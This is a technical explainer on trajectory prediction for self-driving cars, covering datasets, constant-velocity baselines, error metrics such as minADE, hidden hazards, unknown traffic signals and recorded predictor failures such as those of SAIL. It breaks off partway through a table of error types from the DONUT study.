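# Unsafe forecasts in autonomous driving: hidden hazards, unknown traffic signals and the limits of constant-velocity prediction

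## What does a self-driving car's forecast rest on?

Motion forecasting, or trajectory prediction, is the part of automated driving that estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these estimates because braking and steering take time, so whether its current speed is safe depends on where the van ahead and the pedestrian at the kerb will be in three or five seconds. The estimates are based on a short record of recent motion, a map, and sometimes the colour of the traffic lights. This is enough for most driving, since traffic mostly keeps moving as it was. Forecasts are less reliable when this information leaves out something that is about to change a driver's behaviour, such as a hazard behind a parked lorry or a signal that the car's cameras cannot read.

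### From sensors to a plan

Suppose a self-driving car is following a delivery van towards a junction with traffic lights. Both are travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the van blocks much of the view ahead. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes traditional self-driving software as a pipeline with separate modules for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

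A forecast starts with what the car's sensors detect. Cameras record colour and outline but give poor depth. Lidar, which times laser pulses, locates objects accurately, but its returns are sparse and its range is typically 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, but locates objects less precisely. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, give these figures and argue for using the sensors together, because each type fails under different conditions. Companies disagree about combining them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several sensor types indispensable, while Tesla's robotaxis use cameras alone, as Nebot and Berrio Perez report. Either way, all the sensors are on the same car, so a van hides much the same area from each of them.

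Perception software then marks the van with a three-dimensional box in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one track. This stage outputs a list of each object's type, position, size, heading and velocity, updated several times a second. In a strictly modular design, the forecasting software receives this list but not the camera image, so it has no information about the van's brake lights unless an engineer has added a field for them.

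The prediction model (the predictor) takes the tracks and the map and returns possible future paths for the van and everyone else on the list. The planner combines those paths with the car's own route and chooses a path and speed, which the control software turns into steering, throttle and braking. If the forecast has the van rolling through the junction at 10 m/s, the planner can hold the car's speed. A serious chance of the van stopping would justify widening the gap before the van starts to slow.

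### What goes in and what comes out

*Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) defines the task formally. Xᵗ denotes the states of all road users at time step t, with t = 0 as the present. The predictor receives the last H steps, X⁻ᴴ⁺¹ to X⁰, and must estimate the next T steps, Y¹ to Yᵀ. A state usually contains a position and may also include velocity, acceleration and heading.

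*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor designed for rare and dangerous situations. Its inputs are the past motion of the target vehicle, the motion of its neighbours, and a vector map of lanes and crosswalks. It outputs K alternative paths, called modes, each with a probability. It needs several modes because the target vehicle might go straight on, turn or stop, and an average of those paths could run somewhere no driver would go. The task formulation in *SAIL* does not include the state of traffic lights, but some other predictors do use it. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) gave some of their test models signal states as an optional input, alongside the road map and the interactions between road users.

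What a predictor can learn to use also depends on its training data, and much of the published research draws on two datasets. nuScenes, which nuTonomy (later Motional) released in 2019, contains 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, annotated twice a second. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, introduced by Ettinger and colleagues, contains more than 100,000 20-second segments from six American cities. Waymo's researchers searched a far larger collection of recorded driving for merges, unprotected turns and other interactions, then cut the results into 9.1-second scenes.

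| | nuScenes | Waymo Open Motion Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Motion history | up to 2 s | 1 s |
| Sampling rate | 2 Hz | 10 Hz |
| Prediction horizon | 6 s | 8 s |
| Signal states | absent from the original release | included, with many gaps |

These histories are short. Two seconds of nuScenes data contain only five positions, as *ITPNet* (2024) points out. A van at 10 m/s travels 5 metres between one position and the next. The Waymo data record positions five times as often but cover only half as much time. Entrants to Waymo's public forecasting challenge must predict the motion of up to eight road users per scene, each as 16 positions half a second apart, according to Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page.

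The nuScenes map marks where the traffic lights are and which lanes they control, but not what colour they were showing, so *Interaction-Based Trajectory Prediction Over a Hybrid Traffic Graph* (2020) treats every light in nuScenes as unknown. OpenLane-V2, a later extension by other researchers, added the lights' real-time status, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025). Models trained on nuScenes without that extension have no signal colours to learn from. The Waymo dataset has a field for the state of each light, but *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found 71.7% of signal states missing or unknown.

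### Constant velocity, and how researchers score a forecast

The simplest forecast assumes that each road user keeps its present speed and direction. This is the constant-velocity model:

x(t) = x₀ + v₀·t

Here x₀ is the present position, v₀ the present velocity and t the time ahead. For the van it gives 30 metres in three seconds. The formula does not use the map, the lights or anyone else on the road.

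Ettinger and colleagues note that vehicles commonly drive straight at a constant velocity, so they deliberately favoured test objects that do not. For the vehicles among these, the constant-velocity model's error averaged 11.0 metres over eight seconds, against 1.34 metres for their fullest learned model. The comparison gives the learned model an advantage, because it was scored on the best of its six guesses at each path, while the constant-velocity model had only one. Learned predictors can also behave much like the constant-velocity model when their inputs contain no sign of a coming change, for reasons explained in the next section.

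Those figures depend on a few standard error measures:

- Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast and true positions, averaged over all time steps.
- Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step only.
- minADE and minFDE apply to a forecast with several modes. The scorer computes the error of every mode and keeps the smallest. With s(t) for the true position and ŝₖ(t) for mode k, minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖s(t) − ŝₖ(t)‖.
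- Miss rate is the share of road users for whom no mode comes within a set distance of the true position at a chosen time.

Waymo sets separate miss thresholds along and across the direction of travel and scales them by the object's initial speed. The thresholds for an object that starts below 1.4 m/s are half those for one that starts above 11 m/s.

If the van brakes at 4 m/s² from the moment of the forecast, it stops after 2.5 seconds, having travelled 12.5 metres. Suppose the predictor had assigned a probability of 80% to the van continuing at constant velocity (mode A) and 20% to it braking (mode B).

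| | True distance | Mode A (80%) | Mode B (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 s | 8 m | 10 m | 8 m |
| After 2 s | 12 m | 20 m | 13 m |
| After 3 s | 12.5 m | 30 m | 14 m |
| ADE | | 9.2 m | 0.8 m |
| FDE | | 17.5 m | 1.5 m |

The forecast has a minADE of 0.8 metres and a minFDE of 1.5 metres, so it does not count as a miss under a 2-metre end-point threshold. These scores are excellent, but they are calculated from the better mode, which is chosen after the true path is known. A planner has to act before then, and one that relied on the more probable mode would have placed the van 17.5 metres further along than it was.

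Ettinger and colleagues showed that minADE improves artificially as a model offers more modes, since one good guess is enough whatever its probability. Their alternative, mean average precision, penalises confident wrong paths, and Waymo ranks entries to its challenge by a version of it. The measure averages over eight shapes of path, such as straight, left turn, U-turn and stationary, so that common manoeuvres do not outweigh rare ones. Hard braking is not one of the eight, so a van that brakes sharply in its own lane goes into the "straight" group along with ordinary driving.

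### Three gaps in the evidence

Back at the junction, a cyclist rides out from the right on the far side of the van.

The car's sensors have never detected the cyclist, so the car has no box or track from which to make a forecast, however good its predictor. The datasets also leave out fully hidden road users. Caesar and colleagues annotated an object in nuScenes only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, and Fong and colleagues explain that the team discarded boxes without any such points as probably hidden or distant. nuScenes therefore has no data for training or scoring a forecast of the cyclist while the cyclist is fully out of view. Waymo's challenge measures how often a predicted path runs into another object, but it counts only objects that were visible at the moment of the forecast, so a model would not be penalized for predicting a path straight through the hidden cyclist.

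The van, by contrast, is in full view throughout, but the car has no information about the reason for its next move. Until the van's driver reacts to the cyclist, the van's motion history is identical to that of a van about to cross the junction without incident. Even after the driver brakes, the track changes slowly at first. At 4 m/s², a van that began braking 0.3 seconds ago is only 18 centimetres short of where steady driving would have put it. The brake lights are already on by then, and a camera can record them. If the tracker passes on only boxes and velocities, the predictor never receives that evidence. This is a design fault, but correcting it would not help in the second before the driver touches the pedal, when there is no such evidence to pass on.

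A forecast also depends on traffic lights. The van may be slowing for amber, or the cyclist may have a green light on the side road, but the car may lack the state of either signal. Yan and colleagues attribute the missing states in the Waymo data mainly to a car's cameras capturing only the lights for its own approach, and a tall van can block those too. The car may also lack information about other traffic rules, such as a temporary turning ban that isn't on the map. Unlike with the hidden cyclist, the map can at least show that a light exists, so the software has only a few possible states to consider. A later section covers how unknown signals affect forecasts.

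### When one network does both jobs

End-to-end driving systems train the whole chain, including prediction and planning, together for the final driving task. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a pipeline of separate modules loses information at each interface, because the planner works from summaries that omit part of what the sensors recorded. UniAD, an influential end-to-end research system, still detects, tracks and predicts, but its designers optimised those steps to support the plan. Tesla went further in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced the entire stack, from camera input to vehicle controls, with a single neural network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and passes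 on both a list of objects and "embeddings", learned numerical summaries that can carry details the list leaves out. Tsui (2026) writes in *ML at Waymo* that the outputs of the same model include driving actions and predictions of other road users.

A design of this kind can help with the brake lights, since the planning network has access to the camera data, either directly or through the embeddings. It doesn't help with the cyclist, who appears in no camera image or lidar return, or with a signal that faces away from the car. A network trained on human driving may still slow down behind tall vans near junctions, because careful drivers do. That habit would be useful, but the network would have learned it from other junctions, since nothing in the present scene indicates a cyclist.

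Good test scores also do not establish that a joined network uses the evidence it receives. Fong and colleagues recount a finding on nuScenes in which a planner given only the car's own past and present motion outperformed planners that had camera, lidar and map data. The test compared each plan with the path a human driver had taken over the next three seconds, and the car's recent motion was enough to score well on that comparison.

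## Why do predictors continue recent motion when evidence is missing?

Learned predictors tend to continue the motion they have just observed because this keeps the average error small in ordinary driving. Sometimes it is also the best possible forecast, because the input contains no sign of what is about to change a driver's behaviour. At other times the input does contain a cue, such as brake lights or a neighbour's swerve, but the predictor has not learned to use it. The forecast can look the same in both cases, but the remedy for missing evidence is another viewpoint, a radio message or a lower speed, whereas a predictor that overlooks available cues needs better training.

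### A thousand identical histories

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 cars with identical motion histories, all travelling at a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h). Over the next three seconds, 980 continue at the same speed. The other 20 brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, because of something the recording car's sensors did not detect.

The 980 cars travel 15 × 3 = 45 metres. The 20 stop within 1.9 seconds, after 15² / (2 × 8) ≈ 14 metres. Since the predictor receives the same input in every case, it has to give the same forecast for all 1,000 cars, and the best choice depends on the measure of error:

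- The mean position minimises the squared error. It is 0.98 × 45 + 0.02 × 14 ≈ 44.4 metres.
- The median position minimises the average distance, which is what ADE and FDE measure. It is 45 metres.
- The most likely position is also 45 metres.

All three forecasts are within about 60 centimetres of constant velocity. In general, if a share p of the cars brake and end up d metres short of the others, the squared-error forecast falls p·d metres short of constant velocity. The average-distance forecast stays at constant velocity until p passes 50%, so it would still be 45 metres even if 499 of the 1,000 cars braked.

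A forecast of 45 metres has an average final error of 0.62 metres, which would be an outstanding score on any public benchmark. The error is zero for 980 cars and 31 metres for the other 20. A larger network would not improve the forecast, and more recordings of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 2%. To do better, the predictor needs an input that differs between the 20 cars and the 980.

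Some predictors return a bell curve instead of a single point. The best-fitting curve here is centred at 44.4 metres, with a standard deviation of 4.3 metres. The stopped cars are seven standard deviations from the centre, so the curve gives practically no probability to stopping, which happens one time in 50.

### What a second path changes

A predictor with two modes can describe the 1,000 futures exactly by placing one mode at 45 metres with a probability of 98% and the other at 14 metres with 2%. Its minFDE is then zero for every car.

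It is less certain that training produces a braking mode, because a predictor usually has only five or six modes, which must also cover turns and lane changes. In this example, a braking mode would reduce the average minFDE by 0.62 metres, but a mode for a turn would reduce it by 2 metres if 10% of cars took that turn and ended 20 metres from the straight path.

Even a well-placed braking mode has a probability of only about 2%, and a planner may discount it. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) reports that practical systems usually plan with one prediction per road user. One reason is that an unlikely extra path can make the car react to something that never happens. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, 2024) gives the example of a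 pedestrian walking along the pavement for whom the predictor adds a path across the road. Another reason is that extra paths take computing time, which is limited on board a car.

### When a 2% chance is worth slowing down for

Let C be the cost of a collision and S the cost of a needless slowdown, and assume that slowing down early always prevents the collision. Over the 1,000 cases, a self-driving car that never slows has 20 collisions, at a cost of 20C. One that always slows has 980 needless slowdowns, at a cost of 980S. Slowing is the better policy when 20C > 980S, or when a collision costs more than 49 times as much as a needless slowdown. For any probability p, the condition is:

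C / S > (1 − p) / p

The ratio is 9 when the chance of braking is 10%, and 999 when the chance is 0.1%. The ratio doubles if slowing down prevents only half of the collisions.

A crash that injures someone is far more than 49 times as bad as losing a few seconds, so in this example the planner should act on the unlikely mode. However, the 2% was chosen for easy arithmetic. Braking at 8 m/s² is much rarer than that in normal traffic, so the ratio needed to justify acting is much higher than 49. S also depends on what the car does. It is very small if the car eases off the throttle to lengthen the gap, but larger for an emergency stop, which could lead to a crash from behind. A small probability can therefore justify a mild precaution without justifying hard braking.

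A planner needs the braking path and its probability to make this calculation, but it gets neither if the predictor passes on only its most likely path.

### Tests against constant velocity

If this reasoning is right, constant velocity should be hard to beat wherever past motion gives little sign of a coming change. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found this for pedestrians in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*. They compared the constant-velocity model with neural networks on two datasets, ETH and UCY, which cover 1,950 pedestrians filmed in five places such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each model used 3.2 seconds of a person's positions to predict the next 4.8 seconds. The researchers trained the networks on four scenes and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every scene.

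Constant-velocity prediction had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.39 metres and a final displacement error (FDE) of 0.83 metres. RED, the best neural network that predicted a single path, had errors of 0.44 and 0.91 metres. Some other networks generated 20 paths and were scored only on the best one, so the researchers also generated 20 constant-velocity paths by adding random changes of direction. This reduced the constant-velocity ADE to 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 metres for the best of those networks.

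Schöller and colleagues then measured how much each input influenced the forecasts of two of the networks. The most recent movement accounted for 68% of the influence in a simple network and 80% in RED. When the researchers retrained both networks on that movement alone, the errors did not increase. Adding the past positions of the 12 nearest pedestrians raised the simple network's ADE from 0.42 to 0.47 metres. Adding the neighbours' true future positions, which no real system could have, brought no improvement either.

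The networks did poorly partly because their training was flawed. In four of the scenes most people walked across the picture in one direction, which the networks learned, but in the fifth, outside a hotel, most people walked at right angles to it. Randomly rotating the training paths cut the simple network's ADE in the hotel scene from 1.59 to 0.30 metres and brought its average over all five scenes close to that of constant velocity. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that older positions add little to pedestrian forecasts than that neural networks forecast badly.

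Later tests on pedestrians had similar results. Uhlemann and colleagues tested four newer networks, and one that Schöller and colleagues had already tested, on the same two datasets. None beat constant velocity when predicting a single path, but the networks did beat it when the researchers counted the best of 20 paths. Much of the single-path gap came from people standing still, because the networks tended to predict that they would move. Every model, including constant velocity, failed in an example where pedestrians changed from one state of motion to another. Zabolotnii and colleagues replayed more than four hours of sensor data from a self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia, through a complete set of driving software. None of the four networks they tested beat constant velocity with a single path, although the researchers had to use networks trained on other datasets.

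For vehicles, the evidence is mixed. In *SIREN-Bench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic around ambulances and other emergency vehicles, where drivers brake, pull over or change lanes to make room. On average, none of the seven learned predictors beat constant-velocity prediction. But the test used only seven recorded episodes, and they did not retrain the predictors for the simulator, so the unfamiliar setting may explain some of the gap.

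Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, ran a much larger test with recordings from six American cities. Their network received five seconds of motion history, but no map and no information about nearby road users. Its error was 30% lower than constant-velocity prediction for vehicles, but about 8% higher for pedestrians. The network did about as well on straight paths as on turns, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that it had learned typical speed profiles, such as a car slowing for a junction, but they did not test this. If they are right, the result fits the example of the 1,000 cars, because a network can tell from a car's history that it has begun to slow and can learn what usually follows.

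| Test | Road users | Horizon | ADE, constant velocity | ADE, best learned model (one path) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schöller and colleagues | pedestrians | 4.8 s | 0.39 m | 0.44 m |
| Uhlemann and colleagues | pedestrians | 4.8 s | 0.52 m | 0.56 m |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | pedestrians | 4.8 s | 1.61 m | 1.75 m |
| Zhu and colleagues | simulated vehicles | 5 s | 1.44 m | 1.88 m |
| Gadzhiev and Morochko | 92% vehicles | 6 s | 4.40 m | 3.11 m |

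The errors are comparable only within a row, because the tests differ in data, horizon and method.

### Is continuing simply the right forecast?

This tendency arguably needs no fixing, because 980 of the 1,000 cars did continue, and a predictor that forecast braking every time would be 31 metres out in 98% of cases. Some researchers build the tendency in deliberately. Huang, Tompkins and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction*, start every pedestrian on a constant-velocity path and train a network to predict only the corrections. They argue that people with no reason to change course should be expected to walk on, and they report that the method transfers better to unfamiliar places.

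The objection is correct about the single most likely path, but that doesn't mean a planner should rely on it. The planner has to weigh a 31-metre error that could end in a crash against slowdowns that do little harm.

The 2% is also an average over all the situations that the predictor treats as similar. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cars were passing a parked lorry near a crossing, and 15 of the 20 emergency stops happened there. The chance of braking is then 7.5% beside the lorry and about 0.6% elsewhere. Beside the lorry, the cost ratio that justifies slowing drops from 49 to about 12. A predictor or planner can use the visible lorry and crossing even though the pedestrian behind the lorry is hidden. Whether continuing is statistically correct therefore depends on the evidence that the software takes into account.

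### Cues that are present but unused

Now suppose the input includes brake lights, which were on for all 20 cars that stopped and for 10 that braked briefly and carried on. Two thirds of these 30 cars stopped, so the best single forecast for them is 14 metres, and a constant-velocity forecast would be a mistake.

A network may still not learn to use the lights, because training adjusts it to reduce its average error, and a rare cue has little effect on that average even when it prevents very large errors. Using the lights would cut the average final error over all 1,000 cars from 0.62 to 0.31 metres. That gain of 31 centimetres would be less than 4% of the average final error of Gadzhiev and Morochko's network, which was 8.25 metres.

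Some events are so rare that the network's training data may not contain one. If an emergency follows one in 100,000 similar histories, a dataset of 100,000 such histories has a 37% chance of containing no emergency. The next section covers recorded failures in rare situations, including those of SAIL.

Training can also teach a network a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the driver's behaviour in the recordings but is not the reason for it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied this in networks that learn to act by imitating an expert. In their example, an expert driver waits at a red light, braking at every time step until it turns green, then accelerates. A network that repeats the expert's last action is wrong at only one step in the recording, but if it drove the car, it would never move off. The traffic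 light is in the camera image throughout, so missing evidence does not explain the failure.

Wen and colleagues looked for the same habit in six simulated robot-control tasks. In all six, the imitating network's next action was easier to predict from its previous actions than the expert's was. The networks that repeated their previous actions most tended to perform worst. They controlled robots rather than forecasting traffic, but consecutive moments in recorded driving are also strongly linked.

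The link between past and future motion also makes the problem hard to detect. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) point out in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* that researchers usually test driving planners on recordings in which the future closely follows the past, so a planner that extrapolates can score well. Their own test, which uses Waymo data, pairs the same one second of history with several destinations, so continuing the recent motion cannot be right for all of them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that nuScenes planners relied mainly on the car's own motion because the driving scenes were relatively simple.

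Predictors may also make poor use of evidence from other road users, which matters because a driver often brakes for someone the self-driving car can also see. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) measured how much each input improved a forecast by removing inputs in different combinations. On two pedestrian datasets and nuScenes, the predictors used only the target's own past. On a sports dataset, where players constantly react to one another, the same predictors did learn to use the other players. They were therefore able to learn from interactions, but training on the traffic data did little to encourage this.

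More recent predictors do respond to neighbours, though often to the wrong ones. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label the road users in Waymo scenes who could influence a driver's behaviour, then deleted all the others. This changed minADE by 25% to 38%, when it should have made no difference. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each neighbour separately and found that a few improved the forecast while many made it worse. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the predictors did only slightly better than they would have by ignoring neighbours. In the predictor they examined most closely, the harm was much greater on new scenes than on training scenes, which suggests that the predictor had memorised irrelevant details.

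*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) gives the clearest example of a shortcut in a driving planner. The planner drives in CARLA, a widely used simulator, and receives the exact positions of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles, so no sensor can miss them. It learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by a rule-based program. It scored higher than that program on one benchmark and set a record for learned planners on another.

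The researchers then altered scenes by hand to see what the planner was responding to. In one test, roadworks blocked the car's lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pull out. The planner correctly waited while the car pointed straight ahead. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming vehicles were still in the input. This happened in all four scenes they tried. The rule-based program had pulled out only when the road was clear, and the training data contained only successful manoeuvres. In that data, the road was always clear when the car was at an angle, so the planner did not need to check for traffic again once it had started to pull out.

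Other changes caused similar failures. The planner steered around roadworks because of the traffic cones, and when the researchers removed the cones but left the warning sign, it drove at the obstacle. In another scene, a parked car was about to pull out. The planner slowed as it approached, but when the researchers placed it less than 6 metres from the parked car, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h. Its training had not included such a late manoeuvre.

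All of this happened in simulation, and Gerstenecker and colleagues note that some of the faults may be specific to CARLA's scenes or to the program that the planner imitated. Poor sensing cannot be the cause, because the planner was given perfect positions. The researchers also tried giving the planner its own current speed, which should help it judge when to brake, but overall performance fell, so they left the speed out.

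## What do the recorded failures of recent predictors show?

Researchers who publish a new predictor often report a few of its failures. Many seem to result from missing information, though the researchers seldom tested that explanation. In others, the cause was visible. The most detailed account of failures is for SAIL, a predictor for rare situations that Rao and colleagues presented in April 2026. Its only inputs are motion histories and a map, so its results give some idea of how much predictions can improve through better training without better input data.

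### Three kinds of hard case

Most research on the long tail counts a case as hard if it is rare or if a predictor gets it badly wrong. Rao and colleagues object that a rare situation can be easy to predict and a common one can be dangerous. They give every case three scores:

- Prediction error is the minFDE of Trajectron++, an older and widely used predictor, on that case.
- Collision risk is the highest inverse time-to-collision between the target and any other road user. With Δc as their relative position and Δv as their relative velocity, it is the maximum of [−Δc·Δv]₊ / ‖Δc‖², where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s would hit it in 2 seconds, so it scores 0.5 per second.
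- State complexity is α·(largest jerk) + β·(largest yaw rate). Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, yaw rate is how fast the vehicle is turning, and α and β are weights. A van that goes from steady driving to braking at 4 m/s² within half a second has a jerk of 8 m/s³.

A van that brakes hard for a hidden cyclist would score high on complexity and probably on error. It could still score low on risk, because the formula covers only road users in the recording, and the cyclist would not be in it.

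All three scores depend on what happened after the forecast, so a car cannot calculate them while driving. SAIL learns to estimate them from the history and the map.

### What the training does

SAIL's training makes altered copies of each motion history by smoothing out small wobbles, shifting the whole path, deleting some of the points or keeping only one stretch. A small network chooses the alteration based on the three scores. Contrastive learning then adjusts the network's internal summaries so that copies of the same history end up close together and different histories end up far apart. Different histories that look alike get extra weight.

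The software also sorts the summaries into five groups once every five passes through the data. A second round of contrastive learning then makes the summaries within each group more similar, giving the most weight to those that are least alike. This is meant to keep rare manoeuvres distinct from common ones.

The estimated scores matter most. When Rao and colleagues stopped training the network to estimate them, its final error on the hardest 1% of cases rose from 1.58 to 2.10 metres.

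None of this adds an input. Deleting points from a history prepares SAIL for a target vehicle that briefly disappears from view, but not for a visible vehicle that reacts to something hidden.

### Results, including hard braking

On the full nuScenes test, SAIL's most probable path ended an average of 6.45 metres from the true position after six seconds, compared with 6.99 metres for the next-best predictor in the comparison. The closest of its five predicted paths ended 2.42 metres away on average. In half of all cases, none of the five ended within 2 metres of the true position.

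Rao and colleagues also sorted vehicles by how they moved and compared SAIL with Q-EANet, a predictor from 2024. These are the final errors after six seconds:

| Vehicle behaviour | Q-EANet | SAIL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt deceleration | 1.15 m | 1.08 m | 6% |
| Sharp turn | 1.37 m | 1.28 m | 7% |
| Abrupt acceleration | 1.14 m | 1.01 m | 11% |
| Normal | 0.89 m | 0.78 m | 12% |
| Abrupt lane change | 1.64 m | 1.41 m | 14% |

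SAIL's average error of 1.08 metres overstates how well it predicts hard braking. The error is measured only on the best of the 25 paths SAIL was set to produce. The complexity score also covers the whole recording, including the two seconds before the forecast, so some of these vehicles may already have been braking when SAIL made its prediction. The average therefore does not show how SAIL performs when a vehicle brakes without warning.

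Some of the braking errors were avoidable. Rao and colleagues show examples in which Q-EANet and stripped-down versions of SAIL overshot the point where a braking vehicle stopped, while the full version of SAIL came closer. All versions of SAIL had the same inputs, so the histories or the map probably contained signs of the braking that the weaker versions missed.

### Why the hardest 1% has two different errors

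Rao and colleagues report that SAIL has a minFDE of 1.58 metres for the hardest 1% of nuScenes cases in one table and 17.21 metres in another. The two tests differ in three ways.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL's minFDE on the hardest 1% | 1.58 m | 17.21 m |
| Prediction horizon | 2 s | 6 s |
| Paths per forecast | 25 | 5 |
| Which cases are "hardest" | those that Trajectron++ got most wrong | those that SAIL itself got most wrong |
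| SAIL's minFDE on all cases | 0.23 m | 2.42 m |
| SAIL's lead over the next-best predictor on the hardest 1% | 28.8% | 8.4% |

The six-second horizon in the second test is inferred from the test's average over all cases, which is identical to SAIL's six-second result on the full dataset.

Averages over all cases show the effect of the horizon and the number of paths without depending on which cases count as hardest. With 25 paths, extending the horizon from two to six seconds raises the average error from 0.23 to 0.88 metres. Then cutting the number of paths to five raises it to 2.42 metres. Together, these changes increase the average error about tenfold and the error on the hardest 1% of cases by a similar factor, from 1.58 to 17.21 metres.

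The second test is more informative about safety. Its six-second forecasts are closer to the time a planner needs, and it ranks each predictor's own worst cases, so a predictor can't score well merely because it fails on different cases from Trajectron++. In this test, the hardest 5% of cases account for 22% of SAIL's total final error. The 28.8% improvement that Rao and colleagues emphasise comes from the first test.

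### Hard to predict and dangerous are different things

Rao and colleagues compared two groups of cases, the 5% with the highest prediction error and the 5% with the highest collision risk. Of the cases in at least one group, 1.4% were in both (the Jaccard similarity).

If there were 10,000 cases, each group would contain 500. An overlap of 1.4% would mean that the groups share about 14 cases, since 14 / (500 + 500 − 14) ≈ 1.4%. Two random groups of 500 would share about 25 cases, a Jaccard similarity of 2.6%. The cases that were hardest for Trajectron++ to predict were therefore no more likely than others to be among the most dangerous, and perhaps less likely.

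The overlap shrinks from 10.7% for the top 20% of cases to 1.4% for the top 5%, but random groups would show nearly the same decline, from 11.1% to 2.6%. The trend is therefore weak evidence for Rao and colleagues' view that the types of hard case become more distinct at the extremes. The complexity score is linked to the other two, however. In the top 5%, it shares about 46 cases per 10,000 with prediction error and 54 with collision risk, roughly twice what chance would give.

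The overlap is probably small in part because, as Rao and colleagues suggest, vehicles following each other closely count as dangerous but are easy to predict. SAIL was still less accurate in the most dangerous cases, with a final error after six seconds of 1.50 metres for the riskiest 1% and 0.79 metres for cases outside the riskiest 5%. Even so, a predictor can improve greatly on the cases with the largest errors without improving much on the most dangerous ones.

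### Four scenes where SAIL failed

Rao and colleagues end their analysis with four failures. In two of them, the view was badly obstructed. The target vehicle braked in an emergency, but SAIL's forecast stayed close to constant velocity. According to the researchers, the motion history contained too little evidence of the danger, such as a hidden obstacle or another vehicle braking abruptly.

The other two scenes were at open junctions with little traffic and no signal information. In one, the vehicle stopped at the stop line, but SAIL predicted that it would drive on. In the other, the vehicle stopped behind another vehicle, and SAIL also failed to predict the stop.

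Rao and colleagues conclude that such failures are often linked to missing or barely observable information, and propose radio messages between vehicles and roadside equipment as a remedy. Their explanation is plausible, since a predictor with no sign of a coming stop should usually forecast that the recent motion will continue. But four scenes chosen as illustrations cannot show how often this happens, and there is no count of obstructed scenes in which SAIL's forecast was accurate.

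The failures in these scenes also have other possible explanations. Emergency braking is rare as well as hard to foresee, so SAIL might have missed it even with the hazard in its input. At the stop line, the recording car's cameras may have captured the light, but SAIL uses neither images nor signal states, so it may not have received that information.

The vehicle that stopped behind another is the weakest example of an error caused by missing evidence. If the vehicle in front was already slowing or stationary, its motion was a strong cue that SAIL did not use. The unknown signal would explain the error only if both vehicles were still moving normally.

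### An experiment that could settle the cause

To find out whether missing information caused these errors, researchers would have to restore it and see whether the errors disappeared. They would also need to test every suitable case, including those where the vehicle kept going, because a predictor that always forecast a stop would do very well if tested only on cases where the vehicle stopped.

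Traffic signals are the easier case to test. Researchers could take all the vehicles approaching junctions where a camera recorded the lights, then train three copies of a predictor, one with the signal states, one without them, and one with the states shuffled between scenes. If only the copy with the correct states predicted the stops, the missing signal information would be the cause of the failures. If that copy still predicted that vehicles would drive through red lights, the fault would lie in the predictor or its training.

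The signal states must come from direct observation. Yan and colleagues developed a method to fill the gaps in the Waymo data, and at one four-way junction it recovered the missing signal states for an entire approach. But the method uses the recorded paths of vehicles, so it could infer a red light from the stop that the predictor is supposed to forecast and thereby reveal the outcome in the predictor's input.

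For hidden hazards, researchers would need either a second viewpoint, such as a roadside camera, or a simulator that tracks every object. They could then train one copy of the predictor with the hidden road user's position and another without it. If the copy given the position still made the error, that would suggest it used the evidence poorly or had too few training examples.

An easier way to check whether a predictor had enough evidence is to give people the same information. *NightSteps* (2026) tested people and AI models on whether pedestrians filmed at night would cross the road. In a scene from Madrid, a person waited at the roadside and crossed when the traffic light turned green. Neither the models nor the participants had information about the light, so they could judge only from the person's posture, and every model was wrong. Another failure involved a group of pedestrians in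 poor light. All the participants and Google's Gemini model answered that one correctly, so the footage contained enough evidence.

### How common are unexpected stops among large errors?

In *DONUT*, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2025) come closest to counting these failures. Their predictor uses five seconds of motion history and a map to predict six possible paths for the next six seconds. They tested it on Argoverse 2, a dataset recorded in six American cities, and examined by hand 100 scenes in which even the best path ended more than 5 metres from the true position.

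| Type of error | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Forecast too slow | 27 |
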